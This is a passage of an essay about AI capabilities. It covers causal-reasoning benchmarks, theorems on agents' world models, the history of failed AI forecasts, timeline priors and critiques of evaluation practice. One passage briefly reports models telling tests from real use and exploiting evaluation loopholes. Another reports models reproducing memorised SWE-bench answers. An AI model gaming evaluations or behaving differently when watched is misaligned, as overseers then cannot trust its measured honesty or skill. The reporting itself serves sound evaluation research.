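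Another early test supports the parrot objection. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested four models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, on sets of questions drawn from older and newer texts. The models' scores fell steadily as the texts got newer, which suggests that they relied partly on having seen the material before.

Those models are now far out of date. In February, *Better Think Thrice* (2026) still treated counterfactual questions as the clearest example of where language models fail. By October, *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) was reporting CLadder scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that were mostly between 88% and 99%, with a low of about 70%. Pearl's prediction about inoculations does not fit these results well, since CLadder puts the same few causal structures into many different stories.

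But the same paper also gives a reason for caution about high scores. Its analysis of the code that generates CLadder's problems found three levels at which features of a problem can determine the answer in advance. For example, if every problem built on a certain template had the answer yes, a model could learn to recognise the template and answer correctly without doing the calculation. Ye and colleagues' transformers took a similar shortcut when they counted links instead of tracing paths.

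CLadder also supplies the causal diagram and all the numbers. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* points out that such tests measure whether a model can do a calculation when it has everything it needs. A doctor looking at the hospital's records has the harder job of working out which diagram is right, or noticing that the records don't contain enough information to tell.

Data-analysis benchmarks come closer to that job. One example is *CausalDS* (2026), which tests causal reasoning in data-science agents. A high score on such a benchmark would not contradict the hierarchy theorem, because an agent trained on texts about causal inference uses assumptions from those texts as well as the data.

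### What a capable agent must have learned

Test scores can't show whether a system has a causal model or a collection of shortcuts. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind instead asked what any sufficiently capable agent would have to know, however it was built. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), they proved that an agent that makes good decisions under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

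The proof recovers the model from the agent's decisions. In the earlier example with X and Y, suppose the agent is offered a bet that costs 70 cents and pays a dollar if Y is 1. The agent can't see X, but it knows that someone will set X to 1 with probability q and to 0 otherwise.

1. If X causes Y, the chance that Y is 1 is 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q), or 0.1 + 0.8q. The bet is worth taking when this exceeds 0.7, so a good agent switches from refusing to accepting at q = 0.75.
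2. If Y causes X, the chance is 0.5 whatever q is, and a good agent always refuses.

The switch therefore shows which way the arrow points, and where it occurs gives information about the strength of the effect. Richens and Everitt showed that, for almost every environment, enough interventions of this kind, applied to all the variables, reveal the whole diagram and its probabilities. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best possible, the recovered probabilities are slightly wrong, and weak causal links may be missing.

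The 2024 proof covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as a bet on the outcome. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* lists a follow-up paper that extends the result to agents whose actions do affect the environment.

A second theorem assumes less about the agent. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that if an agent can pursue goals with several steps in an environment that stays the same, its choices contain a model that predicts what each action will do. You can extract the model by offering the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose it will try to open a door 100 times, and it can aim to succeed either 30 times or fewer, or more than 30 times. If it chooses the second goal, it is acting as if each try succeeds more than about 30% of the time.

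If P is the true chance that an action leads to a certain state, n is the number of steps in the longest goals and δ is the agent's failure rate relative to the best possible agent, the error in the extracted chance is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, that is about 0.08 with goals of 101 steps and 0.025 with goals of 1,001 steps. An agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action does not need such a model.

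Richens and colleagues tried the method on agents in a small artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The extracted models were still fairly accurate on average, and the error shrank as the agents learned to reach longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random or see only part of their world. The result for agents that see only part of their world has exceptions. For instance, if every state looks the same to an agent, it may not need to know what its actions do.

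A predictive model of this kind is weaker than a causal one. If X and Y always change together, an agent can predict the result of each of its actions without knowing whether X affects Y or Y affects X. It needs to know the direction only if something might interfere with one of them. Adapting to a changed environment therefore takes more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar environment.

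Both theorems establish what an agent must have learned if it is capable enough. They do not guarantee that training will produce such an agent, and passing a causal reasoning test does not show that a language model meets their conditions. Richens and Everitt also make Pearl's point that no agent can learn the causal structure from training data that do not determine it, and they note that no agent can then be robust in their sense.

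### The mathematics and the forecast

Pearl was right that passive records, without causal assumptions, can't determine what an intervention would do. This is a theorem, so later successes of deep learning don't affect it. A company would be making the mistake he described if it trained a network only on the imaginary hospital's records and used it to decide who gets the drug. Richens and Everitt's result also supports his belief that robust intelligence requires a causal model.

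Pearl predicted that machines trained by curve fitting would remain on the first level. This assumed that their data would consist only of passive records, which turned out to be false. Any current language model can explain that the rooster doesn't make the sun rise. Pearl also told Quanta that people would program models of reality into machines in perhaps ten years, and that only after that would machines propose their own. Language models instead learned a great deal about causes from text, without anyone programming it in.

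Pearl's view of machines that learn by acting was better supported, though he probably underestimated them. In 2023 he put reinforcement learning at "level one and three-fourths", arguing that a program that has tried two chess moves can't infer anything about a third, or about two actions combined, without a causal model. The theorems on agents suggest that a program that handles enough new situations well has already learned one, even if nobody designed it in.

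In *Turing Award Winner*, a later conversation with Peterman, Pearl no longer saw a conflict between language models and his hierarchy. He said the models summarise people's interpretations of the world, so they do have information from the higher levels, along with the writers' biases. As a harder test, he proposed giving a system raw data on patients, smoking and cancer, letting it run experiments and seeing whether it could work as an automated scientist. He doubted that a language model could do this without access to what people have written.

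This is a fair but demanding test of whether a machine can discover causes for itself. Pearl admitted that a physician with only raw data would face the same difficulty. He thinks people have an advantage because they are born with a rough causal template and a strong urge to experiment, as when a baby finds out which toys make a noise. Whether a machine can acquire something equivalent through training is an empirical question. The hierarchy theorem doesn't rule it out for a machine that can run its own experiments.

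## How much should past wrong predictions about AI count now?

Pearl's forecast about curve fitting is one of many well-known forecasts about AI that have failed, some because they were too optimistic and others because they were too pessimistic. Sceptics cite the failed promises as a reason to discount new promises, and enthusiasts cite the failed doubts as a reason to discount new doubts. Both sides rely on famous quotations, some of them misleading and one possibly invented.

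### The promises

In 1958 the New York Times reported that the perceptron would lead to a machine that could "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The newspaper attributed this prediction to the US Navy, according to an article in The Conversation that quotes it to warn against similar claims today. Rosenblatt himself announced only a machine that would identify its surroundings without human training. But according to the article, he thought of the perceptron as a foundation for a conscious, humanlike machine.

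The Navy's prediction had no deadline, so it is hard to call false. Machines can now talk, see and write, though this took more than half a century and vastly larger networks.

Herbert Simon's four forecasts of 1957 are easier to score because he gave each one ten years to come true. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus quoted them in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) and hoped that researchers would meet in November 1967 to compare them with what had happened.

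| Simon's forecast for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | AI systems had done so by October 2026 at the latest, when they refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis |
| A computer will write music that critics find aesthetically valuable | Hard to score, since critics disagree |
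| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs or statements about them | This had not happened by 1967 and still hasn't |

Simon was right that computers could win at chess and prove important theorems. But winning at chess took four times as long as he expected, and proving an important theorem may have taken almost seven times as long.

In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original sources for the foundation Open Philanthropy, doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI, because the surrounding passage is about the division of labour. Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in work on rough ground, in face-to-face services and in some kinds of problem solving.

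The context only partly excuses Simon's prediction, because he was badly wrong about what machines would be able to do by 1980. He thought they would be technically capable of every job, though he did not predict that everybody would be out of work, since people can have a comparative advantage in jobs that machines could also do. As Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM, he also expected machines to match the brain's ability to solve problems and handle information within a decade.

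In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half. In 1962 he gave the date as 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent" machine in about 1994, plus or minus ten years. Between 1959 and 1970, his predicted date slipped by about 15 years.

Marvin Minsky's most famous prediction may be a journalist's invention. In 1970 Brad Darrach wrote in Life magazine that Minsky expected "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" within three to eight years. Muehlhauser found that Minsky denied saying this as soon as the article appeared. Bertram Raphael, who worked on the robot Shakey and spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also misspelled Shakey's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald".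 Yet The Conversation presents the prediction as Minsky's. Minsky did write in 1967 that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence "within a generation", so he was too optimistic even if he never made the prediction in Life.

These men were also more optimistic than most of their colleagues. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. No such machine existed by 2022, as the largest group had predicted.

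### The doubts

Dreyfus's most famous mistake is partly a legend. He reported that a ten-year-old novice had beaten one chess program, written by Newell, Shaw and Simon, in October 1960. *MacHack Attack*, an article on Chess.com, instead reports him as asserting that no program could beat even a ten-year-old. He also wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". This described the programs of 1965 and may already have been out of date, since a program written by MIT students could beat amateurs by 1962, according to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*.

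Richard Greenblatt, an MIT programmer and a good chess player, tried to improve on the students' program by adding fifty rules of thumb. In 1967 his program, Mac Hack VI, played Dreyfus and won. *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017) notes that Dreyfus had called himself a rank amateur. The game showed that a program could now beat an amateur, but it didn't test what computers could eventually do.

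Dreyfus also argued that people have ways of handling information that no digital computer can reproduce. One is "fringe consciousness", the vague awareness that lets a chess player sense which part of the board matters before working through any moves. He concluded that some kinds of intelligent behaviour would require an entirely different sort of computer, for which the human brain was the only existing model.

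In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) replied that Dreyfus took the failure of one method on the small machines of the day as proof that every method would fail on every digital computer. Papert argued that nobody could conclude this without asking what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. He was right about chess, where Deep Blue won by searching through moves, the approach Dreyfus considered inadequate, at a speed nobody could have reached in 1965. Yet twenty years after his reply, Papert himself doubted that neural networks would work at a larger scale.

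Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, but after reading the original paper he found it largely correct and impressive in hindsight. He thinks Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the symbolic methods of the time. On that reading, Dreyfus was right about language translation, which hand-written rules never did well. US government agencies had already spent about $16 million on translation. But he was wrong that good translation would take a new kind of machine, because the networks that now do it run on digital computers.

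Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made a better forecast. He said in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a machine in which no single component has a simple function and components work together in groups. This fairly describes a neural network. In 1963 he added that he did not expect spectacular results from imitating nerve cells within the next decade or two. Few people quote this forecast, perhaps because it turned out well and so can't be used as a warning.

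The best-known doubt of recent years is the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in March 2022. Marcus argued that larger networks would still lack real understanding and reliability, and that AI needed to combine networks with symbolic methods. ChatGPT came out that November. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts. The claim in Marcus's title was wrong, but his complaint about reliability has some force because models still make mistakes.

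Mathematics scores show that the field was far from hitting a wall. When the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of hard mathematics problems, came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's article from that month, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Epoch had revised the tier in the meantime, so the scores are not exactly comparable, but the revision does not explain a jump of that size.

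Experts have also predicted some advances too late and others too early. A table in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares their predicted dates for particular tasks with what happened. They expected AI to write simple Python sorting programs by 2026, and it did so in 2021. They expected it to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020 and to fold laundry as well as people by mid-2021, but it had done neither when the table was made. Discounting every prediction by the same amount would have corrected some of these errors and made others worse.

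### A count of dated predictions

The most cited attempt to go beyond anecdotes is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). It uses a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, for example by taking the middle of a range.

The data gave some support to the popular joke that AI is always about 20 years away. Of 62 predictions labelled as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years in the future, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. There was little support for another theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life. Armstrong and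 Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting when human-level AI would arrive.

That conclusion relied on a misread spreadsheet. As Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explained, the database had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. The column they apparently used recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority instead of, say, a model or a philosophical argument. An expert who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert. Five people, including Good and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again:

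| Forecasters | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

People working directly on general intelligence were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years, though Armstrong warned that the data are very sparse. This doesn't show that they knew more, because people who expect something soon have more reason to work on it.

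The sample also has problems. Muehlhauser looked at 65 individual forecasts from the same collection and found that 46 came from just three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Armstrong also reduced each survey to its median answer, so a survey of 67 scientists would count no more than one writer's guess. And the failed predictions had to have short deadlines, since a forecast made in 1970 for 2050 could not have failed by 2012.

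The study's better argument, which does not depend on its data, is that experts tend to judge well when they get quick feedback on repeated tasks, and nobody forecasting human-level AI had ever had such feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished work that needs only time and money from work that needs a new idea, because when the second kind will be finished is much harder to predict. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem from 1859. Mathematicians seldom tried to predict when someone would prove it, and the proof came in November 2026, with the help of AI.

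Forecasts that look only a few years ahead can be checked against what happened. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* analyses forecasts that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019 from the forecasting site Metaculus. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. An earlier analysis of 64 AI questions found only weak and inconclusive evidence of a bias towards faster progress. Older forecasts can rarely be checked this way. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to score forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead and found many too vague to judge.

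Current forecasts of human-level AI still differ by decades. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, November 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests, said 2047. The milestones differ, and the panel answered in April and May, before some of this year's most striking results, but neither difference seems large enough to explain a gap of twenty years.

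### What seventy years without success implies

Readers can use the history of AI without trusting any forecaster. Researchers have been trying to build human-level AI since a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and after 70 years they have not succeeded. A version of Laplace's rule of succession, an early formula from probability theory, turns that fact into a forecast.

Suppose the chance of success, p, is the same every year but unknown. Before the first year, each possible value of p gets a weight proportional to (1 − p)^(b − 1), where b reflects how hard the task seems. The chance of success in the first year is the average value of p, which is 1/(b + 1). If that chance is 1/100, b is 99.

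A year of failure makes high values of p less plausible, because it multiplies the weight of each value by 1 − p. This has the same effect as adding 1 to b. After n failed years, the chance that the next year fails too is therefore

(b + n)/(b + n + 1).

To find the chance that m more years all fail, multiply m of these fractions together, adding 1 to n each time. Every numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (b + n)/(b + n + m). The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

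m/(b + n + m).

With n = 70 and m = 10, this gives the chance of success by 2036.

| First-year chance | b | Chance of success within the first 70 years, as seen in 1956 | Chance of success in the next 10 years, as seen in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 98.6% | 12.3% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 41.4% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 19.0% | 2.6% |

Someone who started with the first row's estimate would have been very surprised by 70 years of failure, and should now be much less confident. Someone who started at 1/300 has learned little from the failure, because they would have expected it. If you had thought all three rows equally plausible in 1956, the first row's weight would now be only about 1%, because it fitted the record so badly. Averaging the last column with the updated weights gives about 4%.

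This calculation does not use failed predictions. The 70 years without success would be just as informative if Simon had never made a forecast. His mistakes are evidence about how well AI's founders could judge the difficulty of their own work, and perhaps about how well today's researchers can. They are not additional evidence that the work is difficult, so anyone who counts both the 70 years and the failed predictions is counting much of the same evidence twice.

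### Counting effort instead of years

The formula treats 1957, when a handful of people worked on AI, as an attempt equal to 2026. Davidson (2021) tried to correct this in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. Davidson defines artificial general intelligence as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains the basic model, in which each calendar year is a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. Davidson also considered versions in which a trial is a certain amount of researchers' time, or of computing power used to develop AI.

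This changes the answer because research effort has grown so much. Suppose, for simplicity, that the amount of AI research has doubled every decade since 1956. If the first decade counts as 1 unit, the seven decades so far add up to 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 = 127 units, and the next decade will contain 128. If we divide the past effort into 70 equal trials, the next ten years will contain about 70 more trials instead of 10, and the three chances in the last column rise to about 50%, 29% and 16%.

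In 2021, counting only calendar years and assuming a 1/300 chance of success in the first year would have given about a 4% chance of success by 2036. Davidson's central estimate was about 8%, partly because he also counted effort, and he thought other reasonable choices could give anything from 1% to 18%.

Counting effort seems more sensible than counting years, since progress comes from research rather than the passage of time. But later researchers may achieve less per year than earlier ones did if the easy discoveries have already been made. The size of a trial is also arbitrary, because someone has to decide how much work gets the first 1/300 chance. If each trial in the example were a tenth as large and the first still had a 1/300 chance, the result would be 41% instead of 16%.

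The semi-informative priors method shows how quickly extreme confidence should fade after repeated failure, but it can't settle an argument between someone who says 3% and someone who says 30%. One reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, the version of Epoch AI's explanation posted on the forum LessWrong, called the method useless, which is too harsh, and objected that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" with a definite chance of success.

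The starting date also matters. Someone might argue that serious attempts began only with AlexNet in 2012, which leaves 14 failed years. With a first-year chance of 1/2, the chance of success in the next ten years then rises from 12.3% to 40%. With a first-year chance of 1/300, it rises only from 2.6% to 3.1%.

### When direct evidence should win

All these versions ignore what AI can do, so they are only a starting point. Chess shows how misleading they can be when better evidence is available. By the start of 1997, 39 years had passed since Simon's forecast without a computer becoming champion. With a first-year chance of 1/100, the rule gives a 1/139, or 0.7%, chance of success in 1997. But Deep Blue had already beaten Kasparov in one game in February 1996, and anyone who knew this had good reason to ignore the 0.7%. Deep Blue went on to beat him in a match in May 1997.

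Bayes's rule shows how to combine a starting estimate with evidence of this kind. A 5.6% chance is the same as odds of 10 to 169. Suppose you observe something that is 20 times as likely if human-level AI will arrive within ten years as if it won't. Multiplying the odds by 20 gives 200 to 169, or a chance of about 54%. Starting from 2.6% would give 35% instead, and starting from 12.3% would give 74%.

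The important question is how much more likely the evidence would be if human-level AI were near than if it were far off. History is a better guide to this than to the starting estimate. According to a 1983 account that Muehlhauser quotes, early AI researchers believed a program that mastered chess would have captured the core of human intelligence. They were wrong, because a program could win at chess without being able to do much else. Deep Blue's victory was almost as likely if human-level AI was 50 years away as if it was 10 years away, so it should hardly have changed anyone's estimate.

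Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher on machine translation, described a similar mistake in a passage that Dreyfus quotes. Researchers had solved many problems in their first year and thought they would soon have a working system. But those were the easiest problems, and the "few" that remained were much harder.

The FrontierMath result should count for more than Deep Blue's victory because a general-purpose model achieved it. But it should count for less than it would if most work resembled a mathematics problem with one checkable answer. People can reasonably disagree about whether such a result deserves a factor of 2 or 10, and disagreements like this probably explain some of the gap between today's forecasts.

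The evidence also has to be independent. A model that does well on one mathematics benchmark will probably do well on the next, so multiplying the odds once for each benchmark would count the same evidence more than once, as certainty factors did.

### Which failures to count

Bold predictions that fail are easier to remember than cautious ones. Simon's forecast of twenty years is much more quotable than the one the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider made in 1960. Licklider wrote that people and computers would work as partners before machines could do most of the thinking alone, and that this period might last 10 years or 500. Muehlhauser notes that the vast majority of early publications on AI contain no forecast of when human-level AI would arrive. Sceptical researchers may have had less reason to write one.

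The record of failed promises is also shorter than it seems. Muehlhauser places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. The boom of the 1980s was mostly about selling expert systems for narrow tasks. The collection of forecasts contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, all extrapolated from the growth of computing power. A few prominent people promised human-level machines in the field's first two decades, and most of their successors learned to be more careful, so it is misleading to say that AI researchers have been making such promises for seventy years.

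Successful bets distort memory in the opposite direction, because articles are rarely written about people who staked their careers on other technologies that failed. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews recalls acquaintances who staked their careers on AI becoming enormously important. He thought it was a bad bet at the time, but several of them are now among the most influential people in the field.

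Even with a complete record, you would have to choose a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the chance of a new one. Suppose a company announces that its systems will do most office work within five years. If you compare this with the promises AI's founders made with deadlines attached, it looks almost certain to fail. But Haigh points out that people made equally optimistic forecasts in the same years about computer graphics, databases and communication by computer, and that progress eventually surpassed them. You could also compare the announcement with forecasts about language models since 2020, many of which were too cautious. These last two comparisons make the announcement look more plausible than the first does.

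The best class of past predictions to use is the one whose outcomes had causes that still apply. Simon's forecasts failed largely because programs that handled small, tidy problems could not cope with larger and messier ones. His failure is relevant if the company's evidence consists of success on tidy problems, but much less so if the company has already tested its systems on ordinary office work and is predicting that more customers will buy them.

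### A forecast drawn from history

In 2011 the computational linguist Kenneth Church used the history of his field to predict its future. He had helped to bring statistical methods back into research on language in the early 1990s. In *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*, Church (2011) described an oscillation between empiricism, which learns from data, and rationalism, which starts from rules and structures that theorists work out:

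- 1950s: empiricism
- 1970s: rationalism
- 1990s: empiricism
- 2010s: "A Return to Rationalism?"

Church also expected another swing because he thought the easy gains from simple statistical methods would run out. Counting short sequences of words cannot capture a connection between two words that are far apart, as Noam Chomsky had pointed out in the 1950s. Church therefore expected machine translation to use increasingly rich descriptions of grammar, and he urged universities to teach students more linguistics.

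When Church checked the forecast ten years later in *The Future of Computational Linguistics* (Church and Liberman, 2021), he and Liberman reported that the next generation had indeed rebelled, but by reviving neural networks. Nearly all papers at the leading conferences now used machine learning, and many described systems that learned everything from data, without a grammar written by a linguist. Church and Liberman labelled the 2010s "Empiricism III" and called the pendulum metaphor "unfortunate".

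Church was right that short word sequences would reach their limits, and transformers replaced them partly because attention can connect distant words. But he was wrong about where the solution would come from. His pendulum metaphor allowed only for a return to earlier approaches, not for a new way of learning from data.

The pattern was also weak evidence. If a coin toss had decided which of the two approaches dominated each period, three periods in a row would still have alternated a quarter of the time. Church acknowledged that he had drawn the oscillation to make a point, and that it implied a peak of rationalism in the 1930s, when in fact both approaches were prominent. His paper also included a line fitted to actual counts of conference papers, which showed statistical work taking over the field and no sign of that trend ending. The line predicted the next ten years better than the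 pendulum did.

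## What should one ask of a capability claim made today?

Church went wrong by expecting a pattern from the field's past to continue. The past is more useful as a list of mistakes to look for in a new claim. Several of the mistakes described so far have close counterparts in 2025 and 2026.

### Which systems does the claim cover?

After 1969 many people treated theorems about the limits of machines with one layer of learned weights as if they applied to all neural networks. Researchers make a similar leap when they test one language model and draw a conclusion about "AI".

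In *Frontier Lag* (May 2026, revised September), Gringras and Salahshoor measured how often this happens. They searched OpenAlex, a database of academic publications, for papers from January 2022 to the start of April 2026 that matched terms such as "large language model" and "ChatGPT", and found 112,303. A DeepSeek language model read the titles and abstracts and kept the 18,574 papers that tested a named language model on a practical task, in a field such as medicine, law, programming or education, and reported a numerical result. It could also read the full text of 4,766 of these.

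| What the papers did | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Drew a conclusion in the abstract about AI or language models in general | 52.5% | 18,565 abstracts |
| Stated whether the model's reasoning mode was on | 21.2% | 524 full texts about models that have one |
| Gave the date of the test | 18.4% | 4,757 full texts |

The 52.5% is an estimate, with an error range of about 47% to 58%. Gringras and Salahshoor labelled a sample of abstracts themselves, compared 231 of these labels with the program's, and corrected the total for the program's errors.

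A reasoning mode makes a model write a long chain of thought before it answers. The theorems about transformers show that some tasks are possible only with such intermediate steps, so a reader who doesn't know whether the mode was on can't tell which of two very different systems failed. The date of the test matters because companies change their models often, sometimes under the same name.

Gringras and Salahshoor also compared the best model in each paper with the best one available at the time of the test. They used Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and puts GPT-5 at 150. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, which is more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But they usually had to assume that testing took place 180 days before publication, because most papers gave no test date. Among the 746 papers with a stated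 date and a scored model, the median gap was only 3.52 points, so academic tests do lag behind the best models, but it is hard to say by how much.

A result about an old model may still hold for new ones. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the tests, so they can't say how many of the conclusions were wrong, but their figures show how often a reader has too little information to judge.

The missing details weaken some claims more than others. One success is enough to show that some language model can diagnose a rare disease. But if GPT-4o mini fails with its default settings, it doesn't follow that language models can't do it, because that is a claim about every model and every way of using one. Minsky and Papert could make claims about a whole class of machines because they had defined the class and proved a theorem about it, whereas a test only shows how particular models performed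 with the settings used.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) says an evaluator should specify the system's name and version, its settings, the tools it could use, and how much text or computing it was allowed. Small handicaps in each of these compound. If each of nine choices reduces a system's performance by 10%, and the losses multiply, 0.9⁹, or 39%, of its performance remains.

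### Does the test measure what its name suggests?

Eight years before he warned of an AI winter, Drew McDermott wrote a bad-tempered article about his colleagues' habits, *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976). One was giving parts of a program names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL, which he called "wishful mnemonics". Envisioning's *Wishful Mnemonics* explains that the programmer has no evidence that the part does what the word means. McDermott suggested naming the part something like G0034 instead and seeing whether the programmer could still persuade anyone that it understood.

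Benchmark names, too, often describe what their makers hoped to measure. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a score never measures a capability directly. Inferring the capability from the score requires a theory of how that capability produces right and wrong answers, and most evaluators never state theirs.

Suppose a model gets 70% on a multiple-choice test with four options per question. The usual theory equates capability with the average score, so the model can do 70% of such problems. Jo and Wilson describe another theory, from educational testing, that allows for guessing. If the model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, it knows only 60% of the answers, because 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7. If it has also found a shortcut that gets half of the remaining questions right, the same score means it knows only 40%, because 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

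These theories come from testing people and treat mistakes as random. Jo and Wilson point out that a language model's mistakes often depend systematically on the wording or layout of a question. A benchmark usually contains only one wording of each question, so adding more questions won't show how much the result depends on wording.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A safety benchmark named "honesty" may therefore measure only how honest a model is when it recognises a test.

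SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark whose meaning changed while its name stayed the same. OpenAI released it in August 2024 as a test of software engineering. Experts reviewed 1,699 problems and kept 500 they judged good, each a real bug report or request from one of 12 public projects written in Python. The model is given the report and the old code and has to write a fix that passes a set of hidden tests. AI companies routinely quoted their scores on it.

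OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on this benchmark in February. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some hidden tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. One required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

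Those 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If they are all practically impossible without inside knowledge, a model that had never seen the material should score no more than about 84%. A very high score would therefore be a warning sign that the model had seen it. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's chain of thought mentioned a parameter memorized from the project's later release notes.

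The benchmark's problems and solutions were public, so they had ended up in training data. OpenAI used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and all three reproduced parts of it from memory. Gemini produced details of a task and its official solution when given only the problem's identification number.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the benchmark problems that o3 found difficult. The audit shows that a difference of a few points near the top of the scale could reflect memory as easily as skill. It does not show that models are poor programmers, since the faulty tests rejected correct work. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

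OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, on which models showed fewer signs of having memorised the answers. It later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken too. A few dozen faulty questions hardly mattered when the best models solved a fifth of a benchmark. Such faults tend to become visible only once models are good enough that faulty questions make up a large share of their failures.

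### Is a failure the model's or the test's?

A paper published by Apple researchers in June 2025 started an argument, much like the one between Dreyfus and Papert, over whether the failures of today's machines reveal a lasting limit.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make harder step by step:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
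- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides.
- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

Shojaee and colleagues gave models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 up to 64,000 tokens per answer and collected 25 answers for each puzzle size. On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. On harder ones the reasoning models did better, but beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. Near that point the reasoning models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Telling them how to solve the puzzle didn't help. The researchers suggested that current approaches might be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable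 reasoning".

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus. Its most damaging point was that Apple's researchers had included unsolvable cases of the River Crossing puzzle and counted every answer to them as a failure. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs.

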